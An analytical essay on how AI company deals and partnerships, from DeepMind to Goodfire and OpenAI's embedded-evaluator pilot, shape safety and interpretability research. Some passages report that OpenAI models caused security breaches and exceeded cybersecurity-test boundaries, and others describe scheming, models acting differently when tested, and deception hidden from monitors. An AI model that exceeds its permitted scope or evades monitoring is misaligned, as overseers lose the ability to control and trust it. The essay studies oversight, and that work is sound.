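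Google's ownership of DeepMind shows that a buyer can fund long-term research for years. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Under Google, DeepMind pursued projects with no obvious product, including AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

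This record shows that ambitious research can survive an acquisition. It is not good evidence of what most buyers would do, because few companies could absorb such losses. An independent DeepMind might also have found another wealthy backer, as OpenAI did.

The largest reorganisation came in April 2023, nine years after the purchase, when Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain. Researchers at Brain, including Shazeer, had helped to develop the transformer in 2017. In 2022 each laboratory was training its own large language models, PaLM at Brain and Chinchilla at DeepMind. The merger came five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, developed Gemini.

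Google's 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind combined two language-model programmes without a change of ownership or the need for approval from a competition authority. Competition from OpenAI explains the timing better than ownership does. The merger ended some duplication, but it also left one leadership team choosing Google's research directions where there had been two. Work on science continued, with a new version of AlphaFold in 2024.

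Google DeepMind's publications have become a less reliable guide to its research. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position. Fewer published papers on a subject could therefore mean that the laboratory considered the subject more important.

### How these deals avoided merger review

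The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the American authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets, and to wait up to 30 days before completing it. The lowest threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million, far less than Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal. But Microsoft bought no shares, and the authorities do not normally count hiring people as buying an asset. They have generally not counted a non-exclusive licence as one either, because the owner can still use the technology and license it to others. Each part of the deal could therefore fall outside the rules, although together they gave Microsoft most of what made Inflection valuable.

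Fridman argues that existing law already covers such deals. Authorities that order merging companies to sell a business often require them to hand over its know-how, so they could also treat know-how as an asset when employees take it to a new company. The FTC can also disregard a deal structure chosen to avoid notification. In 2019, it accused Canon and Toshiba of using such a structure. Toshiba had sold all the voting shares in a subsidiary for $900 and sold Canon a single non-voting share for $6 billion. The two companies settled for $5 million, which is a weak deterrent at less than 0.1% of the price.

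European authorities acted sooner. The CMA decided that hiring a team with its know-how could count as a merger even without a licence, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in the country. The European Commission closed its case after seven member states withdrew their requests for review.

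In the United States, the FTC opened an investigation of the Inflection deal in 2024 and had published no findings by May 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was starting to examine whether deals of this kind require notification and whether some unreported ones break the rule against avoiding it, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). The law firm Mintz, in *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), expects deals that combine hiring with licences or access to data to draw particular attention. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that these deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

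That month the FTC also asked for public comments on its notification rules, after a court struck down a revised version (Fortes, 2026, *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires*). The request included questions about license-and-hire deals. Ferguson was still gathering views in June, when he said billion-dollar deals of this kind made him "a little nervous" (MLex, 2026).

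Fridman proposes that the authorities consider the size of the payment, the share of staff who move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's previous work. To assess the last of these, they would need evidence about research directions before and after a deal. Timing would matter, because Kazimirov notes that the authorities cannot use court orders to restrict where employees work. Once researchers have joined a new employer, an authority has no practical way to reassemble the old team.

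### What these cases leave out

These deals became known because they involved famous researchers and very large sums. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had each raised at least $193 million. A list of such deals would leave out a startup that ran out of money and closed without a buyer, although its research ended more completely than theirs did. It would also leave out a small team that joined a large company without an announcement.

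Evidence is also missing on how these deals affected the buyers' own projects. When Amazon gave Adept's founders a new laboratory, it may have taken computing power or staff from an existing group. Microsoft may have dropped its own plans for Copilot in favour of Inflection's. The CMA compared the Inflection team's plans before and after the move but removed the details from its published decision to protect trade secrets, so outside researchers cannot check how closely they matched.

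The most serious gap in Kazimirov's study is the lack of a comparison group. All three startups in the study stopped competing to build foundation models. Suppose that 60% of similar startups would have stopped over the same period without a deal. Then the chance of seeing all three stop would be 0.6³, or about 22%, even if the deals had no effect. The result therefore proves little unless we know how often startups without a deal stopped competing.

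Nobody has measured that rate, and individual examples differ. The German startup Aleph Alpha moved away from building general language models in 2024 because it no longer considered them a sufficient business, though it had not sold its team to a larger company. Mistral, a French startup founded in 2023, stayed independent and kept training its own models. Character.AI seems to have lost little through its deal if Aleph Alpha is the comparison, but a lot if Mistral is.

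## Purchases of safety and interpretability groups, and access agreements with them

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI competed with the companies that hired their staff, but a group that tests AI models or studies how they work can have a large developer as both its customer and the subject of its research. A deal can change whose models the group examines and what it may tell the public about them, even if its methods stay the same. In 2026, a company from outside the field bought one such group, a leading developer bought another, and a third refused to sell to that developer but agreed to work inside it.

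### Haize Labs: from leading models to campground software

Leonard Tang started Haize Labs in 2024. The startup did red teaming for the leading AI developers and sold large companies a platform for evaluating and monitoring their AI. Beacon announced on September 17, 2026 that it had bought Haize Labs but did not disclose the price. Tang became Beacon's vice president of AI research, in charge of the AI system that Beacon installs across its 45 companies. Co-founder Steve Li also joined Beacon. The 45 companies serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions. Dina reports that these customers range from campgrounds to construction firms.

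Beacon Software's announcement, *Beacon übernimmt Haize Labs, um KI für die Realwirtschaft voranzutreiben* (2026), emphasises that the team will speed up the use of AI in these companies. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) describes the aim as helping the companies deploy AI they can trust. Both descriptions fit the research group's first priority, AI infrastructure that all the companies can reuse.

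This is still safety research insofar as it keeps AI systems from misbehaving, but a fault in Beacon's software affects only Beacon's customers, whereas a serious fault in a leading developer's model can affect everyone who uses it. Small software companies can rarely afford a red team, though, so Haize Labs may find problems there that nobody else would have looked for.

Beacon does not seem to have bought the team to suppress or neglect its work. It sells no competing test for leading models, and it gave the team a central role. A change in financial incentives is a better explanation, since Beacon earns money when AI works reliably in its own products. Tang's statement about the sale fits this explanation, since he said that the largest corporations would have plenty of AI and that making it useful to other businesses was the harder problem. But a founder who has just sold a company is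 unlikely to criticise the buyer's plans, so the statement is weak evidence of why he sold.

The price would be more informative. If Beacon paid far more than Haize Labs was worth on its own, it probably redirected a healthy business. A low price would suggest that developers were already buying fewer outside tests, and the team might then have left this work anyway. Either way, the loss to the field is probably modest, because other skilled red teamers can test a released model without access to the developer's private data.

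### Promptfoo: an open tool with a new owner

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies find security flaws in the AI applications they build. OpenAI planned to add the technology to Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tool, which also works with models from OpenAI's competitors.

This purchase has a different effect from Beacon's because OpenAI, the buyer, makes some of the models that the software tests. OpenAI benefits if Promptfoo makes its agents safer, but it gains little from finding faults in applications that run on a competitor's models. It might even lose sales if the tool made those applications more attractive to cautious customers. Promptfoo's staff could therefore spend more time on Frontier even if no one decides to drop their other work.

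An open-source licence limits the damage if OpenAI neglects the code, because other programmers can copy and develop it. But as with Inflection's models, the right to do so is of little use without a skilled team to keep the code up to date.

Customers may also worry about confidentiality, as Scale AI's did after its deal with Meta. Promptfoo's users face less of this risk when they run the open-source tool on their own computers, but OpenAI's competitors would still have a reason to avoid buying tests directly from an OpenAI subsidiary.

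Because the code is public, outsiders can check whether OpenAI has redirected the project. Suppose the tool used to support new models from all developers within a week. If OpenAI's models still took a week after the purchase but competitors' models took two months, the project would have shifted toward serving OpenAI, even though it remained open. If support slowed equally for everyone, a smaller maintenance team would be a simpler explanation.

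### Goodfire: a partnership instead of a purchase

In the summer of 2026, Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The need for interpretability research therefore arose partly from OpenAI's own failures.

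Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* gives the company's valuation in February 2026 as $1.25 billion. The price under consideration, more than $5 billion, was at least four times that, a premium of 300% or more. Fons-Rosen and colleagues used a premium of 49% for startup acquisitions in general. Part of the gap may reflect growth in Goodfire's value since February. The rest suggests that OpenAI expected to gain far more from owning the company than its investors had expected it to earn independently.

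The talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* also reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who was a researcher at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. A purchase could have brought Cammarata back to OpenAI, as Google's deal with Character.AI brought Noam Shazeer back to Google.

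Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. This could mean that it hoped to help more developers, or that it expected to be worth more than $5 billion later. If Goodfire stayed independent to serve the whole field, it should keep working with several developers and publish methods that others can use. If it was waiting for a better price, it might sell to a different buyer a year later.

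Anthropic already owned shares in Goodfire, having joined other investors in a $50 million funding round. Its investment in that round was less than 1% of the price that OpenAI considered. The stake probably gives Anthropic little control, but it complicates Goodfire's work for OpenAI, because Goodfire's researchers will now see parts of OpenAI's training process while a competitor owns shares in their employer. Strict confidentiality would protect OpenAI, but it could also keep useful findings from reaching anyone else.

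Under the November agreement, Goodfire's researchers will work within OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models. The main aims are to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match its developers' intentions. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

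The agreement gives OpenAI much of the help it wanted but no control over Goodfire's other projects. Goodfire remains free to work with organisations such as Ai2, a freedom it might have lost as OpenAI's subsidiary. But a customer can redirect a supplier without owning it. If OpenAI came to provide half of Goodfire's revenue, for example, Goodfire would have a strong reason to build its tools around OpenAI's models and problems.

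### Why evaluators wanted to work inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for what it called "embedded assessments" with four groups: Goodfire; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers; METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced models; and Transluce. Altman had promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators employee-like access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

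Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this can be too late, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could cause harm during that time. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and response to warnings, which an outsider cannot judge by questioning the model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

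*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes a similar case and adds that evaluators who work inside the company can get deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI had recent experience with testing outside the company. In August, it disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two external partners (OpenAI, 2026).

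Before the embedded programme began, OpenAI wrote that outsiders add independent evidence to decisions about releasing a model and protect against self-confirmation, in which a team finds what it expects to find in its own work. The new assessments are also meant to give the public a clearer view of how developers manage risks, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Informing OpenAI's decisions can conflict with informing the public, because the evidence that helps OpenAI most may be what it least wants to publish.

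### How the agreements shape the research

All four groups will study alignment or safeguards, but they differ in how much of the research they control.

| Group | What it will study | What it can decide or do | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Run independent tests and publish two reports | Statements by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before publication |
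| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Use its own platform and publish lessons as the work proceeds | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Set its own priorities and revise its experiments | The first phase covers only this run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Use some of its own tools and control the content of its report | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

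METR has considerable freedom in how it searches for problems, but only within the boundaries it agreed with OpenAI. Such boundaries can determine whether evaluators find a fault. Suppose a developer's work has ten areas, two of which contain a serious fault, and evaluators can examine four. If the evaluators choose at random, they have a 67% chance of examining at least one faulty area. If the developer knows where the faults are and chooses four other areas, the chance is zero, however skilled and honest the evaluators are.

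The agreement seems to have deepened Apollo Research's existing work more than it redirected it. Apollo had already wanted to study covert subversion, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint projects with OpenAI, including a study of training designed to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the topics to avoid known faults, since its largest training run and the possibility of covert subversion are both serious subjects.

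Time and staff limit what the groups can learn. Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has only six weeks, but it intends to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access. People working inside OpenAI cannot examine another developer at the same time, so one large agreement can redirect a substantial part of a small group's research for several months.

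The prospect of a second agreement can also influence an evaluator's work under the first. OpenAI has not settled the details of Transluce's return, so until it does, Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Access is valuable, even without payment, to researchers who cannot get the same data elsewhere, so an evaluator may cater to a developer much as a startup caters to a likely buyer.

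OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off rules normally restrict people from moving between an assessor and the company it assesses, because an assessor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient. Transluce's terms also let OpenAI screen individual staff members for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. This protects trade secrets but gives OpenAI some say over who assesses it. A published record of rejected staff members, with reasons but no names, would let readers judge whether OpenAI used this power narrowly.

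### Publication and the right to explain what is missing

Apollo plans one report on whether training rewards subversion, and another on evaluations, internal use and whether safeguards would detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the report's conclusions.

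Transluce has similar rights. It will report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Disagreements go to OpenAI's contact person, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

The right to disclose a refusal is useful even if the underlying evidence stays secret. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a certain training run contains a serious fault. They also believe that OpenAI would refuse access 80% of the time if there were a fault, and 20% of the time, for ordinary security reasons, if there were not. The probability of a fault after a refusal is then

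(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 63%.

Readers who never hear of the refusal would stay at 30%. The right to disclose a refusal therefore gives OpenAI a reason to grant access whenever it has nothing to hide. This incentive disappears if OpenAI refuses all similar requests, because readers then learn nothing about a particular run from a refusal.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the purpose of embedding evaluators. Apollo and GovAI argued for inside access largely because models can be dangerous before their release. Transluce will be able to examine at least one internal-only model, and the board committee can act on Transluce's findings, but the public will learn only the results for released models. If Transluce found a fault in an internal-only model, nobody outside OpenAI could use that finding to check other developers'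 unreleased models for the same fault.

### The objections to the pilot

AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but worries that the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge.

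Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. OpenAI later adopted something close to this format, with four claims for Apollo to assess. OpenAI's announcement described two stages but specified Apollo's access only for the first.

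By December 4, the dispute was about how much of this plan would happen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as limited to one part of a single model's training. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke is right, OpenAI has redirected the research by narrowing its scope, without changing the official question or censoring a report.

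The pilot also falls short of GovAI's recommendations. GovAI called for continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, covering how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned. A six-week visit could miss problems that appear later. But a temporary agreement lets both sides discover practical difficulties before committing to a permanent one.

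The pilot gives these groups much more information than they would get from testing only released models, but less than Altman promised. The greater danger is that the public will treat a favourable report on one part of OpenAI's work as approval of the whole company. The groups can reduce this risk by listing the questions they could not answer as prominently as their findings, which their agreements allow.

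### Should safety researchers work inside or outside?

A safety team owned by a developer can usually study models earlier than outsiders, use more computing power and speak directly to the people who train them. It can also get faults fixed without having to persuade another company. These advantages are largest for problems that appear only during training, because a released model may give few clues about how they arose.

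Outside researchers can work with several developers, compare them, and publish answers to questions that would embarrass one of them. An internal team can have excellent information and still be unable to warn anyone outside. After a series of safety-related firings at OpenAI, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

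The choice between buying a safety team and leaving it independent can be close, as an invented example shows. Suppose an independent team can examine five developers in a year, find four serious faults at each and persuade the developers to fix half of them, for a total of ten repairs. If one developer bought the team, the team might find 12 faults there and fix 90% of them, or about 11. The purchase would slightly increase the number of repairs, but all of them would be at one company. If the independent team published its findings and this led to two more repairs elsewhere, staying independent would lead to more repairs in total.

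Whether buying a safety group is a net benefit depends on how similar developers' models are. If the same faults appear in all of them, one well-equipped internal team could help the entire field, as long as its employer publishes the results. If the faults differ, the other developers lose tests they need. Even the most independent group has little effect if developers deny it access or don't act on its findings.

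Embedded assessments are meant to combine the positions of outsider and insider. The evaluators keep their own employer and some right to publish, but they can use information that normally only staff can see. The arrangement also has weaknesses of both positions, since OpenAI controls the access and the evaluators cannot order it to fix anything. A contract can correct part of this by letting evaluators choose some areas to examine without approval, or by requiring the developer to reply in writing to each serious finding before a release.

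### When interpretability becomes product development

Before its agreement, Goodfire had already turned toward "intentional design", which uses knowledge of a model's inner workings to guide its training. According to Longterm Wiki, this shift started a debate among safety researchers about whether interpretability would remain an independent safety tool.

Training on a measurement can make the measurement less reliable. Suppose an interpretability method detects signs of deception inside a model, and the developer trains the model until those signs disappear. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may still be deceiving them in a way the method no longer detects. If the developer used every available method in training, it would have no independent way to tell which had happened. Using interpretability to improve a model is therefore less worrying if evaluators keep some methods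 out of training.

A shift toward products is hard to detect from the topics Goodfire works on, because the same project can serve both understanding and sales. Its choices when the two conflict would be better evidence. For example, its researchers might discover a strange process inside a model that has no effect on any product test. If they still had time to investigate it, the agreement would have left room for research of uncertain value. Managers would be putting product needs first if they moved the researchers to a fault that customers had complained about.

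How Goodfire measures success would also be informative. A project meant to understand a model should be judged by whether its explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour in new situations. A product project may only need to raise test scores or lower training costs, even if nobody knows why the change worked. If a growing share of projects were judged only by scores or costs, that would indicate a move away from understanding.

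Goodfire's publications could help confirm a change in its research direction. If it published fewer methods that outsiders could test, and more examples of better products without enough detail to reproduce them, the field would be learning less from its work. But confidentiality could produce the same pattern, so records of staff time and project goals would also have to show the change.

None of these changes alone would show that OpenAI was responsible. Goodfire turned to intentional design before the November agreement, and Google DeepMind's team made a similar change without a new owner. The strongest evidence against OpenAI's influence would be a similar change at interpretability groups without such an agreement. The agreement would be a much more likely cause if only Goodfire changed and its new projects closely matched the problems OpenAI had hired it to solve.

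## Whether AI research has narrowed as companies came to dominate it

A change in what Goodfire studies means little without a comparison to what other groups studied in the same years. Some researchers argue that AI research as a whole has concentrated on fewer approaches since large companies began to lead it. To test this, they first need a measure of how varied the field is.

### Measuring variety

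Researchers usually begin with a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same papers, such as "patient", "clinical" and "healthcare". The program then estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. Adding up these estimates across papers gives each topic's share of the field.

The variety of a field depends partly on balance, meaning how evenly its papers spread over the topics. A simple measure squares each topic's share and subtracts the sum from 1, like the originality score for patents. Variety also depends on how different the topics are. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

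D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, added up over all ordered pairs of different topics.

Here p is a topic's share and d is the distance between two topics, from 0 to 1. Topics that often appear in the same papers count as close. D is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random.

The two fields below are invented. Language and image transformers are a distance of 0.2 apart, and each is 0.8 from symbolic reasoning (AI based on explicit logical rules).

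| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Language transformers | 50% | 70% |
| Image transformers | 40% | 0% |
| Symbolic reasoning | 10% | 30% |
| Balance | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Rao-Stirling index | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The Rao-Stirling index is 2 × (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.224 for field A and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.336 for field B. Field A is better balanced, but field B scores higher because almost a third of its papers take a very different approach. The index is therefore the better measure for someone who worries that transformers are crowding out alternatives.

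A third measure, the Weitzman index, adds up distances between topics and ignores their shares. If symbolic reasoning in field B fell from 30% to 1%, this index would barely change. The index shows whether researchers still pursue an approach, but not how much effort they give it.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index use shares, so they describe the direction of research and can fall even while every topic grows.

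### The founding studies

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022, first released in 2020) applied all three indices to AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The data ended in August 2020. The researchers removed 193 of the topic model's 750 topics that were mostly generic academic phrases.

Balance and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) spread to new uses. Both stagnated from 2017, while the Weitzman index mostly levelled off earlier. When Klinger and his co-authors repeated the analysis with other topic models and samples, only some versions showed a decline after the plateau, so the evidence for stagnation is stronger than the evidence for narrowing.

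They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies specialised in subjects such as recommendation systems, advertising and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics and the law.

The gap is less certain when one compares individual organisations. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, companies usually did less varied research than others with a similar output. But the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain in only 5 of the 18 versions of this analysis. Some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

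Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, asked who could still take part in AI research. They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, both AI and non-AI. They treated 2012 as the turning point because a neural network trained on graphics processors won a major image-recognition contest that year, and researchers unexpectedly adopted the method widely.

One study used a technique called synthetic control, which combines conferences on other subjects into an artificial comparison for AI conferences. The largest technology companies published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicted, and the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

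Ahmed and Wahed attribute this "compute divide" partly to unequal access to computing power. Their text analysis found that large technology companies concentrated on deep learning more than universities did, which supports this explanation. The estimates may be somewhat too large, because a company researcher who switched to AI from another subject would have raised the AI count and lowered the comparison count.

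Their study did not measure the variety of topics, but it matters here because Klinger and colleagues found that smaller universities outside the United States tended to do broader research than elite ones. If such universities lose their place at the main conferences, the field may lose some variety too.

### What newer studies show

Both founding studies predate ChatGPT, but later work indicates that AI research has continued to concentrate, at least when measured by broad topics. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), a few dominant themes now make up more of the research at AI conferences than they did in 2017–2020. The trend is strongest at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, where the share of the five largest topics has risen steadily.

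Some older specialities at ACL, such as word sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word a writer intended), have stopped growing or shrunk in absolute numbers. This might be a loss, or large language models might now do the task well enough that few people need a separate method. New specialities have also formed inside the dominant topics, so a finer classification would show more variety than a broad one.

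*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts AI research into 150 topics, of which 45 were gaining popularity, 71 were stable and 34 were declining. It suggests that the dominance of deep learning may explain the declines.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) uses a different method, comparing papers directly by their Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero if two papers use terms in the same proportions and grows as those proportions diverge. Computer science papers have become more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while mathematics and physics papers have hardly changed. Papers in the health and life sciences also seemed to converge after 2022, but much of that convergence disappeared when the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. Research topics can therefore appear to narrow in studies based on wording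 when only the writing style has become more uniform.

None of these results depends on who employed or paid the researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences for company funding. The share that acknowledged such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, because not every paper states its funding. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the study's database did not cover it.

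Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited one another slightly more than other papers did, and they cited more recent work. A preference for recent work could make researchers overlook older alternatives, but the study did not measure whether company funding changed their choice of topic.

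Joint projects with universities are one likely way that companies influence research. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the number of papers with both company and university authors has grown greatly since around 2010. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared these mixed teams with purely academic and purely industrial ones, using about 9,250 papers whose authors had also released code. The mixed teams' research questions and working practices leaned toward those of industry, and their papers and code were more successful.

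Purely academic teams still wrote most of the papers in Houssard's study, and they worked differently from teams with company members, so company norms have not taken over academic AI research as a whole. The comparison also does not prove that company partners changed how academics on mixed teams worked, because academics who already shared a company's interests were more likely to work with it.

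### How much of the research is about safety

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the broadest count, covering 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. One language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on its title and abstract. A second model then checked whether safety or ethics was a main aim and recorded the paper's subfield.

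The table gives Silva's results for the first and last years. The numbers of papers in the two subfields are calculated from their shares. Agent foundations is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Interpretability as a share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
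| Interpretability papers | 19 | about 417 |
| Interpretability as a share of all papers | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent foundations as a share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations papers | 6 | about 8 |

Interpretability lost a large part of its share of safety research because other safety work, especially red teaming and training models to behave as intended, grew faster. Its number of papers still grew about 22-fold, and its share of all AI papers rose. Agent foundations also lost share, but in its case the number of papers hardly grew while the rest of the field expanded enormously. The shares for 2020 are rough, since a single paper made up almost 3% of that year's total.

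Silva wanted to find out whose harms safety research considers. Of the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Although the field is growing fast, research on some of the dangers that leading developers emphasise was also rare. Control, deception by models, dangerous capabilities and biological risks together accounted for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers.

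These counts depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva left out most work on general reliability but included interpretability work even on very small models. An earlier classification used a broader definition, and Silva's first model classified only 27% of that classification's safety papers as safety.

Silva's figures do not show which organisations did the work. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to identify safety and reliability research, and split the credit for each paper in proportion to how many of its authors were at each institution, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

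By this count, 16% of the companies' papers were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The universities still produced more such papers in total (795 against 383 before dividing the credit), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for theirs than any university. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and left research on bias almost entirely to the universities. 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with areas such as medicine, finance or misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities'.

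A narrower definition gives much smaller numbers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It covered only technical work on making AI development safe and put each paper in a single category, so it could not show when a project served two purposes.

The forum post *How much of AI labs research is safety* gave a language model only the titles of 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from DeepMind. The model estimated the probability that each was about safety, and the post rounded these estimates to yes or no. With this rounding, ten papers with a 40% chance each would count as zero safety papers, although one would expect about four of them to be about safety. The lists also differ in kind, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's came from their blogs, while DeepMind's came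 from an index of papers that starts in 2023.

### How much leading companies still publish

Strauss and colleagues also counted each institution's total papers on generative AI. After dividing the credit, they found 969 from Google DeepMind, 369 from Microsoft, and between 62 and 64 each from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure for Meta is probably too low, because they did not search its website. Many of the institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was steepest at Google DeepMind.

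This drop followed a change in company policy. After ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep advances secret and sometimes to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. Google DeepMind later added a tougher internal review and its six-month delay for some papers. The research firm Zeki believes these rules may have made the lab less attractive to researchers, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026).

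Most AI startups publish even less. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis's team at Stanford of all 317 private AI companies that had ever been worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper, meaning one whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. Together, the 317 companies led about one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received almost 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now publish their results.

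A company can make its research look more varied than it is by keeping some results secret. Suppose a laboratory completes 60 projects on language models, 20 on safety and 20 on biology, and publishes them all. If it then continues the same mix of work but withholds half of the language-model results, safety rises from 20% to 29% of its publications, and their balance rises from 0.56 to 0.65. Withholding safety results instead would make its research look less varied than it is.

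### Did companies cause the narrowing?

Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot show whether companies changed the field's direction. Researchers everywhere may have moved to deep learning because it worked. Ahmed and Wahed's estimates concern the opposite effect, that the rise of deep learning brought companies into AI conferences. Variety also rose for about five years after 2012 before levelling off, even though companies' share of AI research was growing during the 2010s. This timing counts against a simple link between more company research and less variety.

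The narrow focus of research at elite universities could mean that deep learning attracted academics and companies alike, but it could also reflect company influence. These universities worked closely with companies, and 60% of the company papers in the arXiv data had a university co-author.

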